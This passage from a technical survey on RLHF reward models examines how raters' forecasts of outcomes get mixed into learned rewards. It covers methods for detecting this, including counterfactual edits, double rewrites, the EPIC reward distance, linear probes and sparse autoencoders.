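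Marklund and Van Roy rule these explanations out by assuming that raters usually pick the clip with the higher bootstrapped return, which choices alone can't confirm. This is still a weaker assumption than learning from a person's actions requires, because a clip shows results as well as actions, and raters can partly see whether their goals are being met. Most people would accept that a rater who says one clip is better isn't deliberately choosing the worse one. The assumption that raters hold one consistent set of beliefs is more doubtful, and the tests below can partly check it.

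### Tests that need new labels

Pairs of clips with the same ending can test a reward model that someone else has trained. In an example from the delivery game, the destination is five cells north of the van. One clip shows the van driving north and then east, and the other shows it driving east and then north. Both clips start and end in the same cells and cost 2, so a rater who follows partial return, regret or bootstrapped return has no preference between them.

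A value-like score is higher for the first clip. It adds up the values of the cells along the way, and the routes differ only in the middle cell, which is four moves from the goal in the first clip and six in the second. Each move subtracts 1, so the totals differ by 2, and the reward model predicts that raters will choose the first clip 88% of the time. If raters split evenly on many such pairs, the score is rewarding nearness to the goal. An advantage-like score passes this test because each clip contains one wasted move and one good one.

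Another approach is to keep the clips the same and change what raters believe. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) did this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. Before rating, one group watched the car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car legally drove the same path in both clips, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

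After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes gave the more cautious ratings 31 percentage points more often than the other person did. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. But everyone rated the same clips and was assigned to a group at random, so the difference must come from the introduction, most plausibly from what people expected the car to do.

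A developer could use the same design on a reward model by training a separate model on each group's labels. The forecast matters where the two models' scores differ. Fitting separate reward and forecast functions for each group also tests the assumptions, because the rewards should match even where the forecasts differ. If the rewards differ too, the groups may have different goals, or the model of how raters choose may be wrong. This method can't find a mistake that both groups share.

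A rater's forecast can be right about the world but wrong about the agent, and correcting it doesn't always help. The value of driving along a cliff, for example, depends on how well the driver steers. In a gridworld with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues generated labels from simulated raters who expected different rates of random error from the agent, and trained agents with various real error rates. When half the agent's moves were random, labels from a rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who expected perfect play. At an error rate of 10%, though, labels from the rater who expected perfect play led to the higher return, 3.1 against 1.5.

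A developer can also use existing labels to fit one model with a forecast term and one without, then compare how well they predict choices not used to fit either model. In the delivery game, the terms for the start and end values improved the predictions. Including the forecast term is fairly safe because, as Marklund and Van Roy note, if raters don't look ahead, the fitted forecast is zero and the reward is still right. But if raters judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment, none of the three models recovers the reward. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would account for raters who partly subtract its value, as people did in the delivery game.

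A learner can also go wrong by assuming that raters consider future outcomes when they don't. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a good state can stay there for a tiny penalty, or move without penalty to a bad state where every action has a penalty of 1. A rater who looks only at the reward within a one-step clip prefers the move. If the learner interprets that preference as an advantage, the agent goes to the bad state.

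None of this carries over directly to chat. Suppose a traveller asks which train to take on Monday for an interview at 10:00, and raters compare two replies. Both clips start from the same prompt, and each reply leads to a conversation that no other reply leads to. The raters' choices therefore depend only on the sum of a reply's reward and the forecast for the conversation it produces. For any reply, a reward of 3 and a forecast of 0 fit the choices exactly as well as a reward of 0 and a forecast of 3, so more comparisons of this kind won't separate reward from forecast.

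A developer would have to supply the shared ending, for example by adding a note to each reply that the traveller followed the advice and arrived at 9:40. Raters then don't need to predict the arrival, so their ratings mostly reflect their opinion of the replies themselves, such as how clear or polite they are. The note has to be specific, because raters will still guess about anything it leaves out, such as whether the traveller had to run.

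### When the rater misreads what happened

Raters can also be wrong about events they have already seen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes believed it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper proposes treating the feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If a developer knows that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, the rater's approval is evidence that grasping is good.

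In this model, a rater judges behaviour by a list of features. Each feature has a true strength in a given piece of behaviour and a strength the rater believes it has. The rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater likes that feature. A developer who knows the believed strengths can work out from the ratings how much the rater likes each feature, then apply those weights to the true strengths.

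In one of their examples, a rater reads four blocks of code, and the features are security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block has a security hole that the rater misses. Because the rater sees no holes in any block, the ratings contain no information about how much the rater dislikes them, and a reward function that gives positive reward to security holes fits the feedback perfectly.

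One more block can fix this. Suppose the rater values valid code at 1 and a security hole at −3. The valid block with the missed hole gets a rating of 1, and a second valid block with a hole the rater notices gets −2. The difference between the ratings gives −3 for the hole, so the developer can work out that the first block also deserves −2. An ordinary reward model trained on both blocks would learn a rating somewhere in between, or learn to tell noticeable holes from hidden ones.

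It is hard to know what the rater missed. Lang and Forré prove that the developer's model of the rater can be inexact if it can represent everything the true model could and the ratings still leave no ambiguity under it. They suggest taking the true features from a large language model's internal activations, and the features the rater believes in from a version adapted to overlook what the rater would. They call the adaptation the most speculative part of the proposal and ran no experiments.

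The learner's own beliefs can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that infers hidden parts of the state with an imperfect model of the environment. Its inference mistakes add a term to the error in the estimated reward, on top of the usual error from limited comparisons. Modelling the rater's beliefs poorly could therefore replace one source of error with another.

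### Editing what the reward model reads

Often a developer has a trained reward model and no raters. The remaining method is to build counterfactual pairs, inputs that differ in one chosen respect, and compare the scores. The three readings of a score lead to different predictions:

| Edit | Score is intrinsic reward | Score is correct value | Score is the rater's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The stated outcome changes from good to bad | No change if the reward lies in the reply; falls if it lies in the outcome | Falls | Falls |
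| (b) The real prospects get worse, but no cue that a rater would notice changes | No change | Falls | No change |
| (c) The cues get stronger, such as more confident wording, but the prospects stay the same | No change, unless people enjoy the cue itself | No change | Rises |
| (d) A success already achieved replaces one that is merely close | Rises a lot if the reward lies in the outcome | Rises a little | Rises a little, or not at all if raters are already sure |

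In the traveller example, the prompt includes a timetable with trains at 9:05 and 9:10, both of which arrive well before 10:00, and a footnote that the 9:10 doesn't run on Mondays. The assistant replies that the 9:05 should get the traveller there on time. The scores that follow are invented. The reply scores 2.0, and rewording it without changing its meaning moves the score by up to 0.2 in either direction.

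For edit (a), the developer adds a note that the traveller arrived either on time or late. The score is 2.4 with the first note and 0.6 with the second, so it doesn't depend only on qualities of the reply. For edit (b), the developer changes "9:05" to "9:10", which sends the traveller to wait for a train that won't come. The score is 1.9, within the range of ordinary rewording. For edit (c), the developer changes "should get you there" to "will definitely get you there", and the score rises to 2.9. For edit (d), the score is 2.4 when the note places the traveller in the interviewer's waiting room and 2.3 when it places them on a train due in five minutes.

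Together, these results suggest that the score reflects a rater's forecast. It changes when the text states the outcome and when the wording is confident, but not in response to a fact that decides the outcome. It is also nearly the same for a likely success as for a real one. If the wrong train had lowered the score to 0.7 and the confident wording had left it at 2.1, correct value would be the better explanation.

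Confident wording may also raise the score simply because people like a confident tone. The developer can check by adding the note about arriving on time to both versions. Once the outcome is known, confident wording gives no further evidence about it. If the gap between the confident and cautious versions shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2, most of the effect came from the forecast, and the remaining 0.2 is closer to a taste for confidence.

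Several details can spoil these tests:

- Edits should leave the prompt alone. Because each prompt can have its own offset, changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" in the question could shift every score. If the prompt has to change, the developer should compare the gap between two fixed replies under each version.
- A lack of response to the wrong train could mean that the network never took in the footnote. Asking the language model from which the reward model was built whether the 9:10 runs on Mondays would help to tell. If it answers correctly, the network at least started out able to use the fact.
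- Confident wording can be real evidence. When the text doesn't contain the answer, and confident replies are more often right, a score that measures correct value should rise with confidence. The timetable removes this problem because it settles the question.
- Cautious wording can also change what happens. A traveller who reads "please check this" may check and find the footnote, so that edit would alter the prospects as well as the cues.

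If the training data contained only conversations that end with the assistant's reply, the notes in edit (a) about what happened next are unlike anything in it, and the score may change because the text is unusual. Comparing a good note with a bad one, rather than a note with no note, removes part of this problem. Another control is a note with bad news unrelated to the advice, such as the traveller spilling coffee on a shirt. If that lowers the score as much as the note about the late arrival does, the reward model is responding to unhappy words.

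### Rewriting twice

Researchers can vary a note about lateness by changing one word in a fixed sentence. Tone is harder to edit by hand across thousands of replies, so they ask a language model to do it, and the model usually changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes almost every time it rewrote a text, whatever they had asked it to change. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the effect of the corrected spelling along with that of the requested change.

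Their remedy is to rewrite the text again, back to its original form, and compare the two rewrites. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ for reply $y$ rewritten to lack some attribute, such as confidence, and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ for the reply rewritten to have it. For a reply to prompt $x$ that starts out with the attribute, the estimated effect on the score $R$ is

$$R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

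Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling, and its effect cancels. Averaging over many replies gives the estimate.

Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and the same when that version was rewritten to begin with a vowel again. The single-rewrite method, which compares the original with the first rewrite, would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. The double-rewrite method compares the two rewrites and gives the correct effect, 0. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the number of mistakes grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

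They also tested the method on a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative, and whose scores should depend little on length. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, comparing long reviews with short ones suggested a large effect of length. The estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from single rewrites drifted slightly. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

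Their proof that the errors cancel assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. Edits to confidence could break the first assumption. Making a reply more cautious tends to add words and making it more confident tends to remove them, so the change in length depends on the direction. The rewriter might also change a fact, which in the train example would turn edit (c) into edit (b). Reber and colleagues say that judging the quality of rewrites is ultimately subjective, and recommend reading them. When the edits target confidence, a developer should also check that times, prices and names are unchanged after both rewrites.

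### Where the true reward is known

In games and simulations the designer knows the intrinsic reward and can compare a learned score with it directly. A plain correlation is misleading, because potential-based shaping can make a harmless score look very different from the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping. It first replaces each reward function $R$ with a corrected version:

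$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If $R$ contains a shaping term, the same term appears in the expectation with the opposite sign and cancels. *STARC* (2023), a general framework for such distances, describes the correction as mapping all rewards that differ only by shaping to a single representative. The EPIC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two corrected functions over some set of transitions.

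An advantage-like score is the true reward plus shaping (when each action has one possible result), so its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0. For a score that depends only on the state the agent enters, as a value-like score does, EPIC's correction just subtracts an average, and EPIC reduces to ordinary correlation. The three chess positions used earlier to define conflation (level, a safe queen ahead, and checkmate) have rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and values of 0, 0.7 and 1. If the agent enters each equally often, the correlation between reward and value is 0.73 and the EPIC distance is 0.37. EPIC can therefore detect a score that rewards being ahead, but not one that rewards progress. A designer who suspects a particular false belief can also compute the values that follow from it and measure how far the learned score is from them.

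Gleave and colleagues used random movement in a maze task to measure how far learned reward functions were from the true reward. A reward function learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.07, and an agent trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. A reward function learned by another method had a distance of 0.57 and led to much worse behaviour.

A small distance is less reassuring over long tasks. With a conflation of $\beta = 0.1$, the distance for the same chess positions drops to 0.03. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the wrong reward is at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2 D/(1-\gamma)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. The factor $K$ is at least 1 and grows when the measured transitions differ from those the trained agents make. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a distance of 0.03 still allows a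 loss of about 50 times the typical reward, even when $K = 1$. The bound is therefore consistent with Marklund and colleagues' result that slight conflation can be disastrous.

The EPIC distance also doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward at every step, so it wouldn't detect a constant that keeps an agent from ever finishing its task.

The choice of transitions matters even more. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 on transitions from random movement and practically 0 on transitions from an expert's routes. The distance rose to 0.40 only on a mixture of the two, which took the agent around the wall and then off the expert's path. An agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as one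 trained on the worst of the learned rewards. A wrong forecast for a rare kind of state could go undetected in the same way, like the beginner's mistake about trapped queens in a set of ordinary captures.

Wider testing can also include transitions that can't happen, such as a van jumping across the map. EPIC's correction includes them because it draws states independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned score can be inaccurate on these transitions because it was never trained on them, and proposes an alternative distance that accounts for the environment's dynamics.

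Chat models have no true reward to compare a reward model with. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward models trained in different ways and trusting a large cluster more, since several methods produced similar results. This would help find errors that come from the training method, but reward models trained on the same raters' labels would also cluster around any mistake those raters share.

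## Looking inside: probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A reward model's internal activations might reveal a mistake that its raters share. If the model separately represents how appealing a reply is, how well its advice is likely to work and how well a rater would expect it to work, a developer could locate each representation and measure how much the score depends on it.

Of the studies described here, only Jenner and Gleave's *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) comes close to testing this directly. They put value into simulated preferences in a toy driving task, then tried to remove it from the learned score. The values were correct, so the study doesn't cover raters' mistakes. The other studies supply tools, or findings about ordinary language models, that could help run a similar test on a chat reward model.

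### Early work on small reward networks

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the true reward in simple games, then checked which pixels the output depended on. In one game, an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The network's output matched the true reward closely, but the network had learned to output about 1 whenever no goal was visible, because an agent that reaches the goal covers it. When the researchers erased the goal, the output was close to 1. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0 even though the agent had just reached the first.

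Agents trained on this score did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals. So finding a wrong rule inside a network doesn't prove that training on its score will go badly. But Michaud and colleagues point out that an object that deletes goals would attract an agent trained on this score.

Jenner and Gleave simplify a learned reward before looking at it. They search for the potential $\Phi$ that brings the shaped reward as close to zero as possible on average:

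$$\min_\Phi\; \mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big|$$

The simplified reward has the same best policies as the original and is easier to read. In a ten-by-ten grid, a single reward at the goal was disguised by adding shaping based on distance, and the method recovered something close to that single reward.

Jenner and Gleave's direct test used mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. They computed the optimal value function, used it to shape the true reward, generated preferences from the shaped reward and trained a reward model on them. Raters who judge by advantage would give much the same preferences. Simplifying the learned reward made it much easier to read, though some noise remained, which they attribute to errors in the learned reward.

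This method can remove value from the score only if value enters as the change from one state to the next, rather than as the value of each state. It also needs transitions between states, so it can't be used on a model that scores single replies.

### The score as a sum

The last step of most language reward models is simple enough to take apart. After reading a reply, the network holds a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

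$$\hat r = w \cdot h + b$$

If an edit to the reply changes the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the score changes by exactly $w \cdot \Delta h$. In the earlier invented example of the traveller who needs a Monday train, confident wording raised the score by 0.9, and recommending the train that doesn't run lowered it by 0.1. Suppose the confident wording moves the hidden state 3 units along a direction $u$, where $w \cdot u = 0.3$, and the choice of train moves it 4 units along another direction, $v$, where $w \cdot v$ is only 0.025.

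A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a quantity from these numbers. If the states are equally noisy in both directions, a probe would distinguish a running train from a cancelled one more reliably than confident wording from cautious wording, because the gap is 4 units for the train and 3 for the wording. Yet whether the train runs has only a ninth as much effect on the score as the wording does. An accurate probe shows that the states contain the information, but how much that information affects the score depends on $w$.

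Each layer adds two outputs to the hidden state, one from an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other words, and one from an MLP sublayer, which processes each position separately. Multiplying each output by $w$ splits the score into one contribution per sublayer. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) did this for two public reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs of replies each. On helpfulness, safety and correctness, the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

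Nadaf then tested whether the sublayers that contributed most were also important causes, by replacing a sublayer's output on the preferred reply with its output on the rejected one and rerunning the rest of the network. For a helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, the final MLP contributed the most, 5.60 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP changed the score by 30.31. Across all 64 sublayers, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

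Nadaf attributes the weak effect of late layers to parallel paths that compensate for them, but no layer comes after the final MLP to compensate for it. Its effect is more likely weak because it adds similar amounts to the scores of both replies. The correlations also come from only one pair in each of three categories. 30 points is almost five times the average gap between preferred and rejected helpfulness replies, so the replacement may have put the network into a state that no real text would produce. The result is still a good reason not to treat contributions as causes.

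Looking only at the last layer may also miss the difference between reward and forecast. The network outputs just one number, so it could combine the two into a general measure of goodness before the hidden state reaches $w$. In Skywork-Reward, the gap between preferred and rejected replies, measured along $w$, reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. A developer who wants to find reward and forecast separately should search earlier layers too.

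### A probing study, step by step

The first step is to write texts in which the three quantities vary independently. For example, a dataset could contain 500 travel questions, each with a timetable and eight replies. The replies are pleasant or curt, recommend a train that runs or one that doesn't, and sound confident or cautious, in every combination. The running train should leave earlier than the cancelled one in half of the questions, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting early departures.

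The developer uses the timetable to label real prospects. For the forecast label, raters estimate how likely the traveller is to arrive on time. For the intrinsic reward label, they rate the replies again with a note on every version saying that the traveller arrived on time. If raters notice that a train is cancelled, their forecasts will follow the real prospects, and the developer will need facts that raters are more likely to miss.

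Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, built a dataset on this principle to separate kinds of goodness. They described 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote each description with four levels of grammatical error. Human ratings of morality and grammar across the 68 sentences correlated at only 0.05. The travel replies should pass the same check before anyone trains a probe on them.

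The simplest probe is a difference of means. The developer averages the hidden states of the replies that raters expect to succeed, then subtracts the average for the replies they expect to fail. If the dataset is balanced, the other differences between the two groups mostly cancel. The developer should test the probe on questions that weren't used to build it, since replies to the same question share most of their words. Cho and colleagues also checked their morality direction on 464 scenarios from other studies.

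Three comparisons help to show what a successful probe has found.

- Shuffled labels. A hidden state in an eight-billion-parameter model can have 4,096 numbers, enough for a fitted linear probe to match almost any labelling of 4,000 texts, including a random one. On new questions, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance.
- Words alone. A classifier that only counts words should fail to tell whether the recommended train runs, because that depends on the reply and the timetable together. If it succeeds, the texts give the answer away.
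- The untuned base model. If the same probe works equally well on the language model that the reward model started from, preference training didn't create the information. The score may still use it.

The last step is to change the hidden state. For a probe direction $p$ of length 1, *One Bias After Another*, a 2026 paper on biases in reward models, uses the formula

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

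Setting $\alpha = 1$ in this formula removes the direction, $\alpha = 2$ reverses it, and a negative $\alpha$ amplifies it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the formula just before the reward head, where the effect on the score is simple to calculate. In the train example, removing $u$ erases the 0.9 and removing $v$ erases the 0.1. Subtracting the same component from $w$ would change the scores in the same way, and *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the reward head itself. At an earlier layer, the developer has to rerun the rest of the network to see the effect, and should compare it with the effect of removing a random direction of the same size.

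Removing the direction gives an internal version of the earlier test with edited replies, which separated a forecast from a preference for confident wording. If the direction encodes a forecast, removing it should shrink the score gap between confident and cautious replies only when the outcome is unknown. If it encodes a preference for confident wording, the gap should shrink about equally with and without the note about the arrival. A null result is weaker evidence, because the network may also store the information elsewhere.

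Nadaf's experiments show why the names of directions need checking. Nadaf added six directions, including confidence and hedging, to Skywork-Reward's hidden state, and each raised the score. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so their directions probably share something that neither name describes. The same model scored confident wording lower in actual text, though Nadaf tested only two pairs. In all six cases, the effect of adding the direction was about 2.9 times the cosine between the direction and $w$, as expected if the addition took place close to the head. If so, the intervention adds little to what the cosine already shows.

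Scoring advice requires a forecast of how it will turn out, so successfully removing that forecast from a reward model may not fix the model. The remaining score would mostly reflect how pleasant the reply is. A developer would want to remove the part of the forecast that responds to misleading cues and keep the part that tracks the advice's real prospects, which is possible only if the network represents the two separately.

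### When different kinds of good share a direction

Cho and colleagues found that language models often conflate different kinds of good. They asked more than twenty models to rate the 68 sentences for morality and for grammar. Qwen2.5 7B's two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar rating of −3.77, and a sentence about paying for clean water in villages 9.29. Grammatical errors, however, hardly affected the moral ratings.

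A similar test used the price of an object mentioned in passing, such as the watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with human ratings of how moral the action was. The largest closed models distinguished morality from grammar, but some smaller closed models still mixed morality with price.

The overlap also appeared inside the networks. Cho and colleagues found directions for moral, grammatical and economic value by difference of means and measured how far each sentence lay along them. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical positions correlated at 0.75, although the sentences were written so that the two qualities were unrelated.

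To test whether the overlap caused the bad ratings, they reversed the moral direction while the models rated grammar and price. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between rated and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, and grammar ratings improved when they intervened in the middle layers. Tasks unrelated to value, such as rating the sizes of animals, showed no consistent change. This is good causal evidence that moral information was interfering, but they used reversal because simply removing the direction hadn't given reliable results, and the 0.55 comes from the most favorable layer.

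The study did not examine reward models or forecasts, but its design could be used to do so. Its results suggest that a probe for forecasts could partly pick up pleasantness even when the texts separate the two. Untuned and instruction-tuned versions of three models showed similar overlap, so a reward model may inherit it from the language model it was built on.

### What language models already hold about success

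A language model's hidden states also contain information about whether its answer will be correct. For a problem with a checkable answer, the probability that the model will answer correctly is the value of the current state under the model's policy. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict this probability. At each point in a solution, training moved the network's prediction towards its prediction at the next point, and at the end towards the actual result.

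Xu and colleagues then deleted inputs to the probe, starting with those with the smallest weights. Predictions stayed about as accurate when the probe read less than 1% of the numbers in the hidden state. They call the remaining inputs value neurons. They also found "dopamine neurons", from which a probe could predict how much a paragraph had raised or lowered the chance of success. That change resembles an advantage, except that it compares the paragraph with what the model usually writes, not with the best available step.

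A common measure for such probes is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The value neurons averaged an AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks before the model had written anything. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the neurons did on both benchmarks.

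Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to 37.0%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 77.0%, and zeroing the value neurons hardly changed performance on factual questions. This shows that the value neurons matter for reasoning, but not necessarily because they represent value. Xu and colleagues note that some may simply have unusually large activations, and removing such neurons could disrupt a long calculation for other reasons.

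Other studies found signals of success later in the text:

- *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that a probe could predict whether a coming intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it, with the strongest signal just beforehand.
- In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe reading the prompt and the first 48 tokens had an AUC of 0.758 on answers that the model had not yet stated. A classifier using only the words had 0.641. The test set included just 45 incorrect answers, and across questions the probe didn't beat every method that reads only the text.
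- Probes that read only the question do better than chance on trivia but have more trouble with mathematics, according to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025).

How far a model has got in its reasoning is another possible confound. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can roughly estimate how far along a solution is. If correct and incorrect solutions in a dataset tend to stop at different stages, a probe for success could be detecting progress instead.

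How researchers train a probe also affects what it finds. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted wrong solutions by sampling many continuations from several points in each. Recoverable solutions could still have reached the right answer from every point tested, while hopeless ones had passed a step after which almost no continuation succeeded. In an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on whether final answers were correct rated hopeless solutions above recoverable ones 76% of the time. A second probe, trained partly on how often sampled continuations succeeded, did so only 40% of the time.

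Both probes read the same layers of the same network, but their training differed in more than the labels, so Subhnil and colleagues can't say how much of the reversal the labels caused. Their probe for final correctness also had an AUC of 0.81, only slightly above the 0.77 of a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work. A developer who finds a "value direction" should report the labels used to find it and the accuracy of a text-only classifier.

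A reward model built on such a network doesn't have to learn forecasting from scratch. Preference training could raise the score along a direction that already predicts success, which would be useful if that direction tracked the real chance of success. But these probes predict whether the model itself will solve a problem, not whether a traveller who follows its advice will catch a train or whether a rater expects the traveller to catch it. None of these studies measures how a reward head weights the signal. A good next step would be to train a success probe on the base model, follow the probe's direction through preference training and measure how much the score changes when that direction is removed.

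### Sparse autoencoders in reward models

Probes find only what a developer has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches without labels, by learning to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. If feature $i$ has strength $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ in the last hidden state, the score becomes approximately

$$\hat r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

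Each feature then has its own price, $w \cdot d_i$, though the SAE never reproduces the hidden state exactly.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the SAE into the reward model, so that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of feature activations, $\sum_i z_i w_i$. Their model, SARM, runs half the layers of a Llama-3 model and passes the result through the SAE. They trained the SAE on about a billion tokens of general text, using only the hidden state at the end of each sentence to get features that represent meaning rather than single words. They then froze the SAE and trained the layers below it and the feature weights on 80,000 preferences.

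GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it. A feature it linked to calculation and programming had a positive weight, and one it linked to harmful advice had a negative weight. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a safety-related feature, scores rose for safe replies to dangerous requests and hardly changed for other replies. Because the score is a weighted sum of features, changing a weight can affect only texts in which that feature is active. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the feature was active selectively in safe replies to dangerous requests.

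Making the reward score readable didn't make it less accurate. The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model nearly twice its size. Replacing the trained SAE with a random layer of the same size lowered the benchmark result to 68.4.

Descriptions of this kind can't show whether a feature's weight reflects a reaction to the text itself or a forecast of its consequences. A rater may mark down instructions for credit card theft because they dislike the text or because someone might use the instructions, and the weight would be negative either way. The labels can also be imprecise. One of the examples for a feature described as ethical considerations is a sentence inviting the user to ask further questions.

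Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained an SAE on the hidden states of finished reward models instead. To find features related to safety, they compared each feature's total activation on chosen replies, $z_i^+$, with its total on rejected ones, $z_i^-$:

$$s_i = \frac{z_i^+ - z_i^-}{z_i^+ + z_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average total across features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

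The highest-ranked feature's label is also easy to misread. GPT-4o described the feature as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory themes, but its positive score means it was more active in the replies people chose. It probably responds to any discussion of such themes, including replies that condemn them.

Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to rank the training pairs. Reversing the labels of a few highly ranked pairs and retraining made the reward models much worse at judging safety but had little effect on how they judged ordinary chat. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised the larger model's safety score from 94.9 to 96.5. These experiments show that the features identify which labels affect a model's safety judgments, but not that a finished model's score depends on those features. Testing that would require changing the model's activations, and the researchers changed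 only the training data.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did change the activations. They compared replies that differed in style, found the SAE features that responded consistently to those differences, and suppressed them while the reward model was scoring. Across six reward models, accuracy on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark rose by an average of 7.3 points. A developer could test forecasts directly by applying the same procedure to confident and cautious replies, with and without a known outcome.

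### Features that detect a finished answer

SAE features can seem to separate good reasoning from bad when they actually detect something much simpler. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a reinforcement learning run and trained an SAE on a language model's hidden states for those solutions. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters.

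The silhouette score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features. Keeping only the features that distinguished the groups and projecting them into a simpler space raised it to 0.79. Much of that increase comes from the selection, since some of the thousands of features will separate 2,000 examples fairly well. An SAE trained on ordinary text gave no such clusters even after a similar selection.

Nagilla and colleagues then looked for simpler explanations. A classifier using only words and short phrases had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. A classifier using only three features of form (length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed final answer) had an AUC of 0.70, though this figure varied widely between subsets of the data. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Most of the apparent difference in reasoning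 reflected whether the solution was finished.

A study of reward and forecast could run into the same problem. Replies with good prospects may also be longer and end more neatly, which may lead raters to expect more of them. An SAE feature for completeness would then correlate with real prospects, raters' forecasts and perhaps what people enjoy reading. Researchers can control for this by matching finished and unfinished replies on the quantity of interest, or by including completeness as a fourth factor in the dataset.

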